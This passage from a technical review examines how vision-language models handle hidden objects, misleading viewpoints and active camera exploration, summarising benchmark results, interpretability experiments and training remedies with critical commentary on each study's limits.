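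SpinBench mostly states the new viewpoint in words, so it is a weaker test of whether models can read an observer's facing direction from a picture. Xiao and colleagues tested this by using a separate program to estimate the direction and drawing the observer's axes on the image. Accuracy on perspective-taking questions rose substantially, which suggests that the models also had trouble finding the direction. This may now be GPT-6 Astra's main difficulty. On 20 of *SpatialToM*'s questions about another agent's frame, the model scored 75% from images and 100% with full written records of the home.

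## Do models know when to look again, and from where?

Models often fail to notice that they need another view, and when they can move, they often stop in the wrong place. They do better when told that they need another view. In one 2026 test, GPT-5.4 picked the most informative of five views 71% of the time when asked to. It succeeded only 29% of the time when it first had to notice that its own view was misleading.

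A robot can often answer a hard visibility question by taking a few steps. Suppose the camera on the floor plan belongs to a robot, and someone asks whether the box or the mug is farther north. The robot needs three abilities:

1. **Noticing that the view is insufficient.** The robot can see the mug but not the box, so it should not answer yet.
2. **Choosing a better view.** Turning right would reveal only the lamp. Moving 1.5 metres west would reveal the box.
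3. **Using the new view.** From the new position the screen hides the mug, so the robot has to combine what it sees now with what it saw before.

### Answering when the evidence has gone

SpatialUncertain, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests the first two abilities in 240 simulated scenes. Across its 5,928 occlusion questions, an occluder hides more and more of a target while the rest of the scene stays fixed. Questions about the position, depth or size of a fully occluded target are unanswerable and make up 22% of the set.

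A second part of the benchmark moves the camera towards one of two objects of the same kind, so that the nearer one looks larger. In just over half of these pairs the objects are identical, and in the rest the nearer one is usually smaller. The last three columns give the percentage of each type of response to these misleading views. They don't always add up to 100 because some answers fit none of the three types.

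| | Occlusion: answerable, correct | Occlusion: unanswerable, correct | Misleading view: true size | Misleading view: abstained | Misleading view: followed appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3 | 51.4 | 22.6 | 6.2 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8 | 49.4 | 32.5 | 4.8 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0 | 21.1 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2 | 8.4 | 26.6 | 8.9 | 63.5 |
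| GPT-4o | 43.7 | 63.6 | 15.0 | 38.3 | 35.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9 | 8.3 | 29.0 | 0.8 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0 | 45.5 | 22.8 | 16.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6 | 42.0 | 3.8 | 27.1 | 65.6 |
| Random guessing | 32.3 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

GPT-5-mini had the best score on answerable occlusion questions and almost the worst on unanswerable ones. GPT-4o was the reverse, because it often abstained, whether or not it should have. Gemini 3.0 Flash came closest to doing both well, but it still gave a definite answer to nearly half of the questions about things it could not see.

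About 62% of Gemini 3.0 Flash's abstentions on occlusion questions fell on unanswerable ones, compared with the 22% expected if it abstained at random. But some of this difference may come from the wording of the questions, since Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on unanswerable questions almost as often without the image as with it.

The models generally did well on questions about whether the target was visible. A model could therefore answer one question by reporting that the ottoman was out of sight and another by placing it left of the table. This suggests that the models fail more at acting on missing evidence than at detecting that it is missing. A guess about the ottoman might be sensible, since furniture tends to stand in predictable places, but if a robot reports a guess as an observation, its user has no reason to check it.

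### Trusting a misleading view

Misleading views caused a different pattern of errors. Six of the eight models answered 66% to 71% of size questions correctly when the camera was about equally far from both objects. From the misleading position, they were correct 16% to 33% of the time and answered according to apparent size in more than half of cases. The more the image exaggerated the size of the nearer object, the more often models chose it.

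GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 abstained more than the other commercial models here, but they were about as likely to abstain when the view was clear as when it was misleading. Misleading views made up 46.6% of the size questions and accounted for 46.8% of GPT-4o's abstentions and 48.2% of GPT-5.4's.

The errors also occur outside simulated rooms. On 35 pairs of real objects, each photographed from two positions, GPT-5-mini contradicted itself about which object was larger in 30 cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 23. In all of these cases, the model chose whichever object looked larger in each photograph.

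### Picking a view and knowing that one is needed

SpatialUncertain has two tasks about choosing views. In the first, a model sees five views of a pair of objects and picks the one that would best support a judgement of size. One view is taken from about the same distance to both objects, and the other four are misleading. The second is the two-stage test, in which a model shown a misleading view can either give the true answer or abstain and then pick the informative view. These are the percentages of successes for the commercial models:

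| | Picks the best view when asked | Answers correctly, or abstains and picks it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9 | 28.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.7 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 50.3 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.5 | 33.8 |
| Random guessing | 20.0 | 30.0 |

The table omits the three open models. The published second-task scores of InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B (0.0% and 3.8%) are lower than their rates of correct direct answers, which should be impossible under the scoring rule.

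Almost all of GPT-5.4's failures on the second task came from answering when it should have abstained. It gave the true answer directly in 15.6% of cases and abstained in 16.7%. To score 28.5% overall, it must have picked the right view in about three-quarters of the cases where it abstained, which matches its success rate on the first task. If it had abstained every time, it would have scored about 71%.

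The comparison does not penalise a model merely for answering, since the second task gives full credit for the true answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than chance at picking a view, so noticing that it needed one would not have helped.

Newer models also underestimate how often missing information would change their answers. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on four tasks. In one task, each model answered questions about a driving scene from three of a car's six cameras and predicted what it would answer with all six. The prompt named the missing cameras. When the models received the other three views, a median of 28.7% of their answers changed, but the median rate of predicted changes was no higher than 9.6% on any of the four tasks. A model that predicts no change has no basis for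 requesting another view. However, the driving task has only 55 questions, and a changed answer is not always a better one.

Models have similar trouble with vague questions. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six models, abstained on 43% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 91% for people. Most of these questions had unclear wording, a false assumption or some other defect, so the result is weak evidence about occlusion.

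### What prompting, training and extra evidence changed

Models became more cautious in general when prompted to decide first whether there was enough visible evidence and whether the viewpoint might mislead, and to answer only if both checks passed. GPT-5-mini's score on unanswerable occlusion questions rose from 8.4% to 30.4%, but its score on answerable ones fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. Because answerable questions are more common, the share of all questions it got right fell from about 54% to 49%. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 3 points on unanswerable questions and lost 6 on answerable ones. The more careful prompt could still be worthwhile for a robot if a wrong answer is much worse than taking a second look.

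Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task, avoided this trade-off. After training on SpatialUncertain's questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved on scenes it had not seen:

| | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, answerable questions correct | 53.1 | 74.6 |
| Occlusion, unanswerable questions correct | 69.3 | 94.7 |
| Clear view, size correct | 15.9 | 79.4 |
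| Misleading view, true size | 3.4 | 13.8 |
| Misleading view, abstained | 37.9 | 86.2 |
| Misleading view, followed appearance | 58.6 | 0.0 |

The model learned to abstain on misleading views but seldom learned to answer them correctly. It also answered many more of the clear views correctly, so it wasn't simply abstaining on everything. The percentages for misleading views are consistent with a test of only 29 questions, so they are rough. The test scenes also came from the same generator as the training scenes, so a model could have learned to recognize visual signs of that generator's misleading views.

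A larger study of driving scenes found a similar benefit from training. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, paired each question with two sets of camera images, one containing the evidence needed for an answer and one lacking part of it. A model passed a pair if it answered correctly from the first set, abstained on the second and marked where the evidence was. Without fine-tuning, the strongest model answered 67.3% of the questions correctly when it had the evidence, but no more than 21.6% of pairs were passed. Fine-tuning raised Gemma-4-12B's pass rate to 63.3%, nearly three times its earlier rate. Marking the evidence is also demanding, so the low initial pass rate does not measure abstention alone.

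SpatialUncertain also compared kinds of extra evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 209 pairs of wall-mounted objects of unequal size from misleading views, with one of three additions:

- **Distances in words.** The prompt stated how far each object was from the camera. The model mostly became unsure.
- **A depth map.** A second image showed near surfaces in red and far ones in blue. True answers rose from 25% to 33%, but answers that followed appearance also rose, from 57% to 65%.
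- **A better view.** A second photograph showed the pair from about equal distances. True answers rose from 25% to 51%, and fewer answers followed appearance.

In principle, the distances were enough to work out which object was larger. If two chairs span 200 and 120 pixels at distances of 1.5 and 3 metres, multiplying pixels by distance gives 300 and 360, so the second chair is larger. But the model has to measure both lengths in the image and then multiply. From the better view, the larger object looks larger, so the extra photograph helped by removing the need for a calculation. That improvement is weak evidence about whether the model can reason from depth. The depth map was also an estimate from another program, so a perfect one might have helped more.

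Even with the better view, nearly half of the answers were incorrect. The model received both photographs, which suggested opposite answers, so to use the new view it had to choose which photograph to rely on.

### Moving a camera through reconstructed rooms

All of these tests supply the views, but in E3VS-Bench, which Sakamoto and colleagues built from reconstructions of real places, the model has to find its own. The camera starts pointed at the relevant object, but from a position where the answer is out of sight, such as the wrong side of an egg carton. At each step the model can move the camera 0.25 metres forwards, sideways, up or down, turn or tilt it by 30 degrees, or stop. If a move would hit something, the camera stays where it is. The episode ends when the model stops or after 25 steps.

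GPT-5.1 then answers the question from the final image, whichever model moved the camera. Differences between models therefore reflect where they stopped, and not how well they read labels. People moved the camera and answered for themselves. These are the average scores on 377 test episodes, where 1 is the lowest and 5 the highest:

| Who moved the camera | Score | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.53 | 11.2 |
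| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 2.79 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 2.75 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.46 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.42 | 15.0 |
| Random movement | 2.28 | 10.2 |

GPT-5.1 scored 3.60 when given a view that human annotators had chosen as sufficient. The score with random movement was 2.28, so good camera control could add about 1.3 points. When the models controlled the camera themselves, Gemini 3.0 Flash gained 0.51 points over random movement and GPT-5.1 gained 0.14. Small differences between models mean little, because the automatic grades correlate only moderately with human grades (0.54).

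One experiment isolated stopping by starting the camera at a sufficient view, where the model should have stopped at once. Gemini 3.0 Flash took 6.6 steps on average and Qwen3-VL-8B took 12.1. They still scored 3.41 and 3.38, so most of the extra steps did little harm. From the ordinary starting positions they scored 2.79 and 2.46, so the larger loss came from failing to reach a good view, although both models also had trouble recognising one.

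Counting was the models' weakest category. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 1.88, slightly below random movement, while people scored 3.59. This may be partly because the test has GPT-5.1 answer from the final image alone. If no single position shows all the objects, a model that explored the room perfectly would still score poorly.

Longer reasoning before each action raised GPT-5.1's score from 2.42 to 2.70. It didn't improve Gemini 3.0 Flash's score, but it increased that model's average number of steps from 11 to 20. Showing models their last three or five images instead of only the current one reduced collisions and wasted steps but didn't significantly improve the scores.

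### Finding hidden objects by exploring

*ESI-Bench* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's choice of views from its ability to interpret them. It has 3,081 tasks in simulated buildings, and two of its 29 task types directly concern hidden objects. In one, the model has to identify an object that has a slightly larger one almost directly in front of it. In the other, the model has to count objects that the researchers placed behind furniture such as cabinets and sofas.

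Each model worked under four conditions. It received the starting view, 30 views from a random path, up to 30 actions of its own, or the views along a reference path that reveals the answer. People did the same tasks. The scores are percentages:

| | Starting view | 30 random views | Own exploration | Reference path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the hidden object: GPT-5 | 32.6 | 26.3 | 47.4 | 86.3 |
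| Identify the hidden object: Gemini 3.1 | 30.5 | 32.6 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| Identify the hidden object: people | 37.9 | 34.7 | 80.0 | 87.4 |
| Count hidden objects: GPT-5 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Count hidden objects: Gemini 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 63.3 |
| Count hidden objects: people | 6.7 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 76.7 |

When given the right views, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 identified hidden objects about as well as people did. Having to find those views themselves lowered GPT-5's score by 39 percentage points, Gemini 3.1's by 18 and people's by 7. Both the models and people did worse with thirty random views than with a few well-chosen ones.

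Counting combined both problems. GPT-5 scored 43 points lower when it explored for itself than when it was given the reference views, and even with those views it got 43% of the counts wrong. The scores are consistent with there being only 30 counting questions, which would make the margins of error wide. Besides showing the right places, the reference path leaves out distracting images and presents the useful ones in order, so some of the loss may come from having to sort through a less tidy record.

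The models were instructed not to answer until they had enough evidence, but they often stopped after a few steps and answered with high confidence. In one example, a model had to tell whether an object was a cupboard or a piano. It guessed cupboard, then moved backwards and to the left. Nothing it saw there contradicted the guess, and it gave the same wrong answer with more confidence. A view from the other side could have revealed the mistake.

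Hong and colleagues measured this habit across the whole benchmark by counting how often an explorer obtained at least one view that could distinguish between competing answers or contradict its first impression. People did so in 62.7% of attempts, Gemini 3.1 in 31.5% and GPT-5 in 28.7%. People also changed their answers after looking further more than twice as often as either model did. Allowing more steps would not fix this, because Gemini 3.1's accuracy levelled off at around 15 to 20 steps and fell slightly beyond 40.

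*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study that shares several authors with ESI-Bench, also found that models scored lower when they explored for themselves, in a different simulator. In it, models explored several rooms and then answered questions about the layout. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% when it received a ready-made record of an exploration and 46.0% when it explored for itself. Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 60.5% to 57.3%. Simple scripted explorers covered the rooms in about 9 steps, while the models needed at least 14 and did not form more accurate maps. When the researchers later moved some of the objects, models often kept reporting the old positions after seeing the new ones. This is a failure of the third ability, because the models had the right view and did not use it.

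### Locating objects in real homes

The most recent test, *SpatialScout-V2* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026), uses panoramic photographs from 100 real homes. The model receives a list of objects, 3,171 in all, and must give the three-dimensional coordinates of each one's centre, which is a much larger task than answering one question. It chooses among the positions where the original camera stood, rotates the view and takes pictures, for up to 120 turns. Everything in the home stays in place, so furniture hides some objects from some positions.

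The model has the exact location where each picture was taken and can use a triangulation tool. If it marks the same point on a lamp in two pictures taken from different positions, the tool calculates where the two lines of sight come closest.

To score an estimate, a program places a box of the object's true size at the estimated centre and compares it with the box at the true centre. The score, called *intersection over union* (IoU), is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. If the estimate for a cabinet 60 centimetres wide is off by 20 centimetres along its width, the boxes overlap along 40 centimetres and together span 80, so the IoU is 50%. An error of 60 centimetres gives zero. The score is very strict for thin objects. A picture 4 centimetres deep scores zero if the estimate is 4 centimetres too far from the wall.

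| | Average IoU, all objects (%) | Average IoU, submitted objects (%) | Objects with IoU above 50% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 10.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15.5 | 21.7 | 11.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15.0 | 19.0 | 9.5 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 8.7 | 8.7 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 placed 66% of the objects close enough for the boxes to overlap at all, so it usually had the right part of the room. GPT-6 Astra was almost as accurate on the objects it submitted, but the ratio of its two averages implies that it left out about 28% of them. It had turns left, because no model used more than 100 of the 120. The scoring doesn't penalize rough guesses, so part of the gap between the two models may reflect how readily each one guesses.

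The stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also used more of their actions for triangulation, about 20% compared with about 11% for DeepSeek and Qwen. DeepSeek and Qwen used more of their actions to take pictures and more often took the same picture twice.

The researchers read 70 attempts in detail, and only six had an average IoU above 50%. Of the 64 failures, 39 included positions that the model had not triangulated, and 21 left contradictory measurements unresolved. In 14, the model had probably marked points on two different objects as if they were the same one. Only six failed because the model stopped before covering the home, and in 14 the model looked around a lot but made little progress on locating anything. In this task, models failed more often at turning their views into positions than at collecting enough views. SpatialScout-V2 has no human scores and no condition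 in which models are given the views, so it cannot show how much better the same models would do if someone else chose where to look.

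## Why do models fail, and what helps?

The errors have more than one cause. Several experiments suggest that image encoders pass on more spatial information than the models' answers reflect, so part of the problem is how the language model uses that information. Results conflict on the other causes, and most of the experiments examined the internals of small open models. Remedies that state the layout of a scene explicitly have helped most. Adding generated views has improved answers to some questions and worsened others.

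### Four explanations

A VLM's image encoder cuts a picture into small squares, called patches, and computes features for each. A component called the merger then compresses these features. In the Qwen3-VL models, it combines the features of each block of four neighbouring patches into one *image token*. The language model processes these tokens along with the question to produce an answer.

Suppose a kettle stands in front of a mug, and a model answers that the mug is in front. The fault could lie at any of these stages, and each explanation predicts something that researchers can check:

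| Explanation | What happens to the depth order | What experiments should find |
|---|---|---|
| It never enters | The encoder registers a kettle and a mug but not which is nearer | Nobody can read the order from the encoder's features |
| It gets lost on the way | The encoder registers the order, but compression destroys it | The order is readable before the merger but not after it |
| It arrives but goes unused | The language model receives the order and answers on another basis | Training the language model alone improves the answers |
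| Habit overrides it | The model gives the answer that usually goes with such a question | Answers change little when the picture changes or disappears |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. For example, a model might have no record of an object's true size and also fail to use the depth order that its encoder does record.

### Tracing a picture through one model

Maheshwari and colleagues looked for the cause of errors inside Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smallest model in their study of occlusion and reflections. They used 163 questions the model had answered wrongly: 56 about removing an object, 51 about revealing a target and 56 about seeing through an object.

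One test measured how much of a model's attention on the picture went to the place where the answer lay. *Attention* is the weight a language model gives each earlier token when it produces a word, and it controls how much that token contributes. If the question is what would become visible without the kettle, the answer should be close to the kettle in the picture but farther from the camera. One program outlined the kettle, and another estimated the depth of everything in the picture. The region at the correct depth was the area around the kettle that lay at least 0.3 metres behind it.

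The correct region received less than 5% of the attention on the picture. The kettle and its equivalents in other questions received more, and about 80% went to the rest of the picture. No layer of the language model concentrated on the correct region.

Maheshwari and colleagues compare the 5% with a chance level of one third because they divided each picture into three regions. But the regions differ greatly in size. A picture in this benchmark becomes about 340 image tokens. If the correct region covers 10 of them, evenly spread attention would give it 3%, so 5% would be above chance. The paper's formula for chance accounts for region size, but its chart uses one third. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model neglected the correct region. The paper shows examples of correct answers in which attention concentrated on the correct region, but it gives no average for them, so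 it's unclear how regularly attention differed when the model succeeded.

The other test, *activation patching*, copies internal states from one run of a model into another:

1. **Clean run.** The model receives the original picture. The researchers record its internal states and the probability of the token it ranks first, for example 0.80.
2. **Corrupted run.** They replace part of the picture's features with random noise, covering either the named object or the region at the correct depth. The probability of the same token falls, for example to 0.30.
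3. **Patched run.** They repeat the corrupted run but, at one stage, copy in the state from the clean run. If the probability returns to 0.80, the copied state carried everything that the model needed to produce that token.

The recovery score measures how much of the loss the copied state repairs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

If patching raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.40, recovery is 0.10/0.50 = 0.2. The researchers patched the model at 17 places. Recovery was close to 1 throughout the encoder, fell to between 0.15 and 0.30 at the mergers, and returned to 1 at the first layer of the language model. They conclude that spatial information becomes inaccessible where the model compresses the image tokens.

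That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the last of these figures. Copying in the clean state of the language model's first layer restored the answer completely. The language model receives the picture only through the mergers, so the information needed for the answer must have survived their compression.

The dip at the mergers could have another cause. This model has four mergers, a main one and three that carry features from earlier stages of the encoder. The paper lists them as separate places, so the researchers may have restored them one at a time. If so, the other three still carried noise each time, and recovery could be low even if no merger had lost information. Restoring all four together would test this.

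The choice of questions also limits the result. The recovery score tracks the token the model preferred, and the model answered wrongly in all 163 cases. High recovery therefore shows that a state can restore the model's wrong answer, not that it contains the correct depth order. The dip might also appear when the model answers correctly, in which case it could not explain the failures. Maheshwari and colleagues present the merger as a candidate, based on a single model, and suggest testing a larger Qwen3-VL model next.

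In the same experiment, noise over the object named in the question changed the model's response more often than noise over the region at the correct depth. This suggests that the model relied largely on the named object, although a difference in size between the two regions could also contribute to the result.

### What the encoder's features contain

A *probe* is a small program that learns to predict a fact from a model's internal state. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the state contains information about that fact, though the model may not use it.

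Zhang and colleagues applied probes to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models they tested on SpatialUncertain. They used pairs of wall-mounted objects of unequal size, mostly seen from positions that made the smaller one look larger. Each probe received the average features of the left and right objects. One version predicted which object looked larger, and the other which was physically larger. Always choosing the more common answer would be right about 53% of the time. The probes easily predicted apparent size from features in both the encoder and the language model, but their predictions of true size stayed close to chance.

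The model's attention also favored the object that looked larger. In 117 cases where the model chose that object, the middle layers of the language model gave it 1.84 times as much attention as the truly larger one, adjusted for the area each covered. In later layers the ratio was 1.54. When the model chose correctly, the ratio in later layers was 0.99, but this is based on only 13 answers.

The probe results fit the first explanation, that true size never enters the model, but don't establish it. These probes could only add up features with different weights, and true size depends on multiplying an object's length in pixels by its distance. A model could store both length and distance, and such a probe could still fail to find true size.

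Fine-tuning the same model suggests that the encoder's output does carry some information about distance. Zhang and colleagues trained only the language model and left the encoder unchanged, yet the model learned to abstain on most misleading views while answering most clear ones correctly. The encoder's output must therefore contain some cue that distinguishes the two, perhaps the slant of the wall or a quirk of the simulator.

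*3ViewSense* (Zhan, Lai and colleagues, 2026) showed models a pile of stacked blocks, some hidden, and asked how many blocks there were. None of the 17 existing models tested got more than 19.0% of the basic questions right, but a probe that used only the frozen features of an image encoder reached 55.8%.

The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on block piles while the models were not. The probe could have learned how many blocks a pile of a certain outline usually contains, without representing the hidden blocks. Even so, the features must distinguish between piles much better than the models' answers do, which suggests that the models don't use some of the information they receive. Similarly, an earlier study found that some internal units in LLaVA-1.5-13B tracked how far a figure was turned, but the model still answered from the camera's viewpoint.

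### Answers that stay the same when the picture changes

*Consistent Yet Wrong* (Bhat and Yamasaki, 2026) shows that a model can be consistent across viewpoints because it keeps giving the same wrong answer. The distance between a table and a lamp is the same from every side of the room, so an accurate model should give the same figure for every photograph. Researchers have sometimes taken such consistency as a sign that a model understands the geometry.

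Bhat and Yamasaki's test, ViewDiag, shows 176 pairs of marked regions from an average of seven views each, in simulated rooms, real rooms and streets. In its 1,308 questions, models had to estimate the distance in metres between the two regions. They measured the models' average error and how varied the answers were. The measure of variety, the effective number of answers, is calculated by squaring each answer's share of the total and dividing 1 by the sum, so a model that used four figures equally often would score 4.

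| | Average error (metres) | Share of answers that were the most common figure (%) | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 4.59 | 1.0 | 450 |
| DepthLM | 5.77 | 3.9 | 147 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 | 19.4 | 12 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 6.40 | 29.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 | 40.1 | 7.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.79 | 55.5 | 3.2 |

ZoeDepth is a program that estimates depth without using language, and DepthLM is a VLM specially trained on distances. The other four are general VLMs. LLaVA-1.6 gave the same figure in more than half of its answers, although the scenes ranged from small rooms to streets.

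Rounding explains part of the contrast. ZoeDepth calculates distances to many decimal places, while a language model tends to give a round figure such as "2 metres", as a person would. But rounding alone is unlikely to make a model give the same figure for half of such different scenes. Much of the error also comes from street scenes. Qwen2-VL-7B was off by an average of 1.0 metre in real rooms and 16.6 metres in streets, so the overall averages are a poor guide to accuracy indoors.

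Bhat and Yamasaki then compared the internal states of three models, using 512 pairs of views for which a model had given the same answer to both views. In Qwen2-VL-7B and DepthLM, the states differed in every pair. In SpatialRGPT, a VLM trained on spatial questions, they were almost identical. The researchers take this to mean that the first two models register the change of view but still give a stock answer, while SpatialRGPT barely registers the change.

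The result for SpatialRGPT is more informative, because two different photographs should produce different states. For the other two models, the data don't fully support the interpretation. A model that worked out the right distance from both photographs would also have two different states and give one answer. Showing that these models encoded the evidence but didn't use it would require comparing correct and incorrect pairs, or probing for the true distance. All three are small open models that were old by June 2026.

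Removing the images tests more directly whether models answer from habit. On MaRiO, Redmond and colleagues asked the same questions with one agent's image or all the images removed. The commercial models' scores fell on every type of question, so those models had been using the images. The open models' scores changed only slightly. On questions about navigation and changes of direction, they often stayed at or above chance with no images, which means much of their score there did not depend on seeing the place.

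The researchers also mirrored the images for these two types of question and swapped "left" and "right" in the wording. The mirrored problem is equivalent to the original, yet only a minority of answers were correct both times. Low accuracy explains part of this, because a model that is right 40% of the time at random would be right both times in only 16% of cases. But scores also fell more on navigation questions that mention directions than on questions about obstacles, where the wording didn't change. Words such as "left" therefore seem to influence the answers separately from the geometry.

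### Where the experiments agree and conflict

In the experiments on occlusion, apparent size and distance, models relied on whatever was easiest to obtain: the object named in the question, the size in the picture, or a familiar number. Reporting missing handlebars as present fits the same pattern.

Studies disagree about where models lose the visual information they need. Maheshwari and colleagues place the loss at the merger. Zhang and colleagues find little information about true size even in the encoder, before the merger. Zhan and colleagues find that the encoder's output contains enough information to count blocks far more accurately than the models do, and Bhat and Yamasaki find that the pattern varies between models.

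Some of this conflict probably arises because the studies asked different questions. Judging an object's true size requires estimating its distance, while the number of blocks in a pile can be estimated largely from the pile's outline. No two of these studies looked for the same fact in the same model. Still, the evidence that models leave visual information unused is stronger than the evidence that they lose it at the merger. Probing and training that left the encoder unchanged both support the first explanation, whereas the patching result can be interpreted another way.

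### Adding generated views

If models fail because they cannot work out how two views fit together, pictures taken from positions in between should help. Redmond and colleagues produced such pictures for MaRiO. They reconstructed a rough 3D model from the agents' images, moved a virtual camera from one agent's position to the next, and used a video generator to turn the result into realistic frames. Four open models then answered the questions with these frames added. The scores are percentages, without and with the extra views:

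| | Occlusion | Relative position | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.3 → 53.8 | 42.9 → 46.8 | 47.5 → 45.2 |
| VLM-3R-7B | 40.8 → 39.4 | 44.0 → 46.0 | 44.4 → 43.8 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 36.5 → 33.6 | 32.7 → 35.6 | 40.5 → 40.2 |
| VST-7B-RL | 38.9 → 36.1 | 38.3 → 41.5 | 41.6 → 25.0 |

All four models improved on relative position, which covers where the agents are and which way they face. This fits the earlier evidence that models have trouble matching views. Only one model improved on occlusion, and the changes there were between 6 and 18 of the 407 questions, so they could be due to chance. Like other generated images, these frames contain no new evidence about what is behind a sofa.

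Distance scores fell for every model. Redmond and colleagues suggest that small geometric errors in the generated frames mislead the models. That may explain the drops of one or two points, but VST-7B-RL fell to about the level of guessing. A drop that large looks more like a failure to process the extra input than slightly wrong estimates.

In *Thinking with Imagination*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) let the model choose which view to generate. The model can output a movement such as "move forward" or "turn left", and an image generator then draws the resulting view. The researchers trained the generator on 544,000 examples of camera movements, and trained Qwen3-VL-8B to use it by rewarding correct answers.

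Without that training, having to use the generator made the model perform worse. On MindCube, a set of questions about scenes shown in only a few views, the original Qwen3-VL-8B scored 36.8% from the images alone and 27.6% when it had to request generated images. After training, it scored 42.7%. On MMSI-Bench, which also asks questions about several images, its score rose from 29.8% to 38.8%.

The generated views account for only part of this gain. On MMSI-Bench's questions about position, the original model scored 30.8%. The trained model scored 36.4% without generated views and 42.3% when it could request them, so about half of the improvement came from the training itself.

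The type of question made a large difference. These are the trained model's scores on the same position questions, in per cent:

| Relation between | No generated views | Generated views required |
|---|---|---|
| a camera and an object | 39.2 | 56.8 |
| two camera positions | 39.1 | 47.9 |
| a camera and a region | 42.2 | 48.1 |
| two regions | 33.1 | 31.7 |
| an object and a region | 36.1 | 31.9 |
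| two objects | 28.7 | 24.3 |

Generated views improved answers to questions about the camera and slightly worsened answers to questions about how objects and regions are arranged. Each drop amounts to only a few questions, but a plausible reason is that the generator often gets a room's contents wrong. By the researchers' own measure, only about 53% of the objects in its views belonged there, and the views included 56% of the objects they should have shown. Such views can still show how turning left changes what is visible, but they are poor evidence of which objects are behind others.

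The model also had to learn when to request a generated view. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded it only for improving on its direct answers, it requested views for just 4.9% of questions. Adding a small bonus for using the generator at least once raised this to 98.1%. The best score came from training in two stages, which first emphasized using the generator and then using it to improve answers. The model then requested views for 61.5% of questions.

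### Describing the scene from the front, left and top

Zhan and colleagues had models describe an object in words as seen from the front, the side and above, as engineers do in drawings. If the view from above shows two occupied squares side by side, and the view from the front shows a stack of two blocks next to a single block, the pile must contain three blocks, even if the original picture hides one of them.

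When the researchers added a written description of the three views to the picture, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on block counting rose by more than 30 percentage points. Most other models also improved. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra did far better on *SpatialToM* when it had written records of the home. In both cases, the text supplied facts that the model would otherwise have had to extract from the picture. The block test used only piles whose three views determine the number of blocks, so a correct description contained everything needed for the answer. The models could evidently reason from a layout once they had it.

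Examples in the prompt were not enough to make models produce the descriptions themselves. Only the strongest commercial models improved slightly, and most open models got worse. Zhan and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-VL-4B to write the three views and then reason from them, first on worked examples and then by rewarding correct or nearly correct answers. The scores are percentages:

| | Original model | After worked examples | After rewards |
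|---|---|---|---|
| Block counting, scenes like those in training | 6.2 | 33.4 | 94.4 |
| Block counting, new kinds of scene | 21.2 | 31.1 | 38.7 |
| Position of objects, new kinds of scene | 46.7 | 72.5 | 76.1 |
| Counting objects, new kinds of scene | 50.9 | 32.4 | 50.9 |
| MindCube | 27.2 | 34.9 | 38.9 |
| ViewSpatial-Bench, camera's viewpoint | 35.5 | 34.4 | 37.1 |

The model almost mastered the neat piles it had trained on but still miscounted most of the irregular ones. It gained only 1.6 points on ViewSpatial-Bench, on questions about the camera's viewpoint rather than another observer's. It gained more on MindCube, but the older, smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 36.1% there with no such training. Worked examples alone made the model worse at counting objects in new scenes and slightly worse on ViewSpatial-Bench.

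To find out whether the three views mattered, Zhan and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same pictures and questions, but with only the final answers. On their own test, this copy did better than the one that learned to reason from views, scoring 80.3% against 70.3% on familiar kinds of scene and 49.8% against 46.6% on new ones. On ViewSpatial-Bench it scored only 7.2%, against 34.1%. They take this as evidence that reasoning from views transfers better. But 7.2% is far below chance, so the answer-only copy had probably lost the ability to reply in the required format. On their own test, where both copies could reply properly, there is no sign that the three views were needed.

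### Finding the picture from a different room

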